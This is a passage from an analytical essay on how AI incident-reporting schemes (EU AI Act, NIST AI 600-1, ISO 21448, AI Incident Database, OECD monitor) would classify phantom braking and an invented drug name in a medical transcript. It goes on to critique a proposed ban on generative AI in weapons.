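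The amendment also sends reports to different authorities depending on who built the underlying model. Suppose two companies sell software that summarises job interviews, and both use the same general-purpose language model, which the first company developed. Each product's summary includes a made-up statement about an applicant's health, and an employer unlawfully rejects the applicant because of it. Under the amendment, the first company reports to the EU's AI Office and the second to a national authority. The AI Office must pass its report on to the national authority, but the national authority doesn't have to pass its report on to the AI Office. The AI Office, which is responsible for the model's developer, might therefore see only one of two identical failures.

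Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting timetable. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists limits of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These limits also depend on the type of harm. If someone died after taking a dose recommended by a chatbot, the developer would have ten days to report it whether the chatbot invented the dose or copied it from a bad website, though the fixes would be different.

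### Three schemes that consider the cause

AI 600-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, lists "confabulation" as one of twelve risks. It defines the term as false or erroneous content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The guide attributes confabulation to the way generative models produce output that resembles their training data but is not always true. This definition is broader than a statement without an adequate basis, because it also covers a common misconception that a model has learned from its training text.

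The wrong drug name in the transcript fits the definition well if the speech recogniser counts as generative AI. Whisper plausibly does, because of its decoder. A frame-by-frame recogniser is more doubtful, although the nurse would see the same wrong word. The guide does not cover phantom braking unless the car uses a generative model. The guide is also voluntary, so the category helps a company organise its risks but does not require it to report anything.

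ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It is usually called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers applying it look for a weakness in the system and a condition that triggers it. A camera system that can't tell dark paint from a solid object has such a weakness, and a bridge's shadow may trigger it.

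ISO 21448 distinguishes between failures that drivers would describe in the same words. It covers cases where the system does not perform well enough, such as a car braking because its detector mistakes a shadow for a truck. It also covers weaknesses in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If a car brakes because a damaged circuit sends false signals, a different standard, ISO 26262, applies. If it brakes because somebody has set up a mirror to fool the lidar, the cause is an attack, which ISO 21448 leaves to cybersecurity rules.

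A carmaker needs detailed records to make these distinctions. It may have them for the first case, but the standard does not require it to publish them, so people outside the company might never learn the cause. ISO 21448 has no category for the medical transcript.

Outsiders attempt a similar analysis in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. It accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, so both cases could qualify if someone published an account of them. One of its classification schemes records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that caused the incident. Because news reports seldom settle such questions, the scheme separates "known" causes from "potential" ones. An editor could list poor generalisation (failure on inputs unlike the training data) as a potential cause of the braking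 without claiming it was confirmed.

The distinction between known and potential causes is sensible, but it is easily lost when someone counts the entries. Suppose 100 entries about phantom braking list false detection as a potential cause, and investigators later confirm it in 20. A chart that combines known and potential causes would show five times as many false detections as the evidence supports.

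### An "AI incident" with no crash

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically sorts news about AI. Its entry on the closed Tesla investigation, *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates*, classifies the case as an "AI incident". According to the summary, no crashes or injuries were reported and the safety risk was low.

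According to the entry, the event counts as an "incident" because the complaints indicated "actual harm or risk" and the malfunction "directly led to safety concerns". Under the OECD's own definitions, an incident causes actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly do so. Risks and safety concerns are not actual harm, so "hazard" would have been the better label on the facts in the entry. The entry lists the type of harm as "Other", perhaps because none of the specific types fitted.

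It also lists "recognition/object detection" as one of the system's tasks. That is a fair description of the software, but a reader might infer that a false detection caused the braking, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

The page labels its summary and reasoning as machine-generated and includes a disclaimer that they do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. One doubtful entry doesn't show how common such mistakes are in the monitor, but it matters for European rules because the European Commission wants its incident reports to align with international initiatives that include this monitor. If one system counts a low-risk braking problem as an incident and the other requires serious harm, their totals can't be compared.

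The table shows what would happen to the two near misses under each scheme.

| Scheme | Braking without a crash | Drug added to a transcript | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | No report, though the driver may complain | Outside its scope | Near misses and distances driven |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report, because vehicle law applies | No report, because nobody was seriously harmed | Near misses |
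| NIST AI 600-1 | No category, unless the car uses generative AI | Confabulation | Any duty to report |
| ISO 21448 | A weakness and its trigger, if the company finds them | Outside its scope | Public access to the cause |
| AI Incident Database | Near harm with a potential cause | Near harm with a potential cause | Events that nobody publishes |
| OECD monitor | "AI incident" in the Tesla entry | Hazard, under its definitions | The line between risk and harm |

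### When a delay counts as a hallucination

Nascimento and colleagues, who fed corrupted perception to simulated cars, use the word "hallucination" more broadly than any of these schemes. The version of their paper published in November 2026 borrows a definition from psychology, in which a hallucination is a perception that has no corresponding stimulus but seems as real as a genuine one. Their six types of hallucination extend well beyond this definition.

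For one type, the researchers delayed the car's information about traffic by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds, so the car had detected real vehicles but received their positions late. For another, they rotated the reported positions by between 5 and 25 degrees, as might happen if someone knocked a camera out of line. For a third, they removed real vehicles from the car's list, so it perceived too little. None of these types makes the car perceive something that isn't there.

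The paper's opening example is an insect that lands on a car's rear camera. Software that combines images from several cameras into a view from above then shows a giant fly beside the car. The camera recorded a real insect correctly, and the error arises when the software places it in the scene.

The broad term "hallucination" suits the simulations, and a regulator could use similar ones to test whether cars with different sensors and networks cope with late or missing information. It would be much less useful as a heading in an incident report, because an engineer would not know whether to look for an overloaded processor, a loose camera or a gap in the training data. A short description such as "Positions arrived 0.58 seconds late" would point to the problem.

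### A ban that depends on the category

In her 2025 paper, Cummings bases a legal proposal on the category. She wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test sites.

She assesses risk by how likely a system is to injure or kill someone if it fails, and by how much its output varies when the input stays the same. A robot vacuum cleaner may move unpredictably without much danger. A weapon guided by generative AI would rank high on both measures. She considers human supervision an inadequate safeguard because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure can become overloaded and accept whatever the machine recommends.

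Her paper separates generative AI, which creates content, from older machine learning, which performs tasks such as detecting and classifying objects. It puts self-driving cars in the second group, "at least for now". But two of the paper's main examples of dangerous error, the truck labelled as a tank and phantom braking, also come from that group, so the proposed ban would not cover the software behind either error, even if a weapon used it.

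Suppose two armed drones fly over the same truck. The first uses an image classifier, which gives "tank" the highest score. The second uses a vision-language model, which writes the word "tank". Only the second drone is illegal under the ban, although both put the truck's driver in the same danger.

Cummings could reply that if image recognition, the older technology, still needs human supervisors on city streets, then a newer and less predictable one should not control weapons. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but she would be assuming that generative systems are worse at the relevant task. The error rates she cites, such as 28.6 percent for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58 percent for a version of ChatGPT in legal analysis, don't measure how well a system identifies vehicles, and they come from models that are now several generations old.

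The condition for ending the ban is also vague. Confidence scores already predict errors to some extent, and Cummings does not say how accurate the predictions would have to be. She calls for better methods across all neural networks, so it is unclear whether a reliable method for language models alone would be enough.

A rule about function could avoid the problem with the two drones. It might forbid software to select a target without a person's confirmation, unless tests in realistic conditions had shown how often it attacked the wrong object and how often it missed the right one. It would apply to both the classifier and the vision-language model. But inspectors may find it easier to check whether a weapon contains a generative model than to measure rare errors in battle conditions. Cummings points out that methods for testing and certifying such systems are still poorly developed. Until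 they improve, a clear ban on one technology could prevent some harm, although it wouldn't prevent similar errors in other weapons.

Cummings also discusses the opposing view that restrictions slow learning. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was in self-driving cars until companies put them on the road and regulators collected data. She accepts that simulation alone probably can't make generative AI reliable enough, and proposes physical test ranges as a safer source of experience.

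### One category or separate rules

There is a good case for broad reporting duties. If the law had required reports only of confirmed false detections, Tesla might have had nothing to report about its cars' braking. A duty triggered by harm or unexpected behaviour also still works when the technology changes, for example when a carmaker replaces a detector with a single network that turns camera images directly into braking commands.

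A shared incident register that recorded each model and its version could reveal patterns that separate agencies would miss. The same speech recogniser, for example, might be used for medical notes, court records and police interviews. If an update made it invent more sentences, each authority might see only two or three complaints and treat them as isolated mistakes.

These reasons for collecting reports together don't justify one safety limit for every system. Suppose a law allowed false outputs in at most 1 percent of cases. A car's object detector that processes 36,000 frames an hour could then report a false obstacle in 360 of them. A speech recogniser could add invented text to two segments of a 200-segment medical consultation. The same limit would ban every leading chatbot if the regulator tested them on the hardest factual questions. It would be far too lax for the car, arguably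 far too lax for the clinic, and too strict for the chatbot.

Limiting only false outputs could make some systems more dangerous by encouraging braking delays like Uber's or speech recognisers that leave out quiet speech. Rules for each function can limit both false outputs and omissions, such as needless braking and missed obstacles for a car, or invented and lost words for a medical transcript.

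The evidence companies need to keep also depends on the function. Investigators need the sensor data, the list of detected objects and the predicted paths from the seconds before an unexpected stop to explain it. They need the recording to check a doubtful transcript, and the question, the model version and any documents the model retrieved to investigate a chatbot's false answer. Under a general duty to keep records, a clinic could keep an incorrect transcript but not the recording needed to check it.

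A sensible system would combine the two approaches, with common rules for when to report and separate rules for what to include. A report could first describe the behaviour, such as "braked from 65 to 45 mph with no vehicle ahead", and give the cause as unknown. Investigators could add a suspected or confirmed cause later. Near misses would need less detailed reporting, because a full report on each of Tesla's thousands of braking events would overwhelm the regulator. A monthly count per million miles, with full records for a random sample, would show whether a software update had reduced the problem. Hospitals could similarly compare a random sample of transcripts with their recordings each month, which would also catch invented text that no nurse had noticed.
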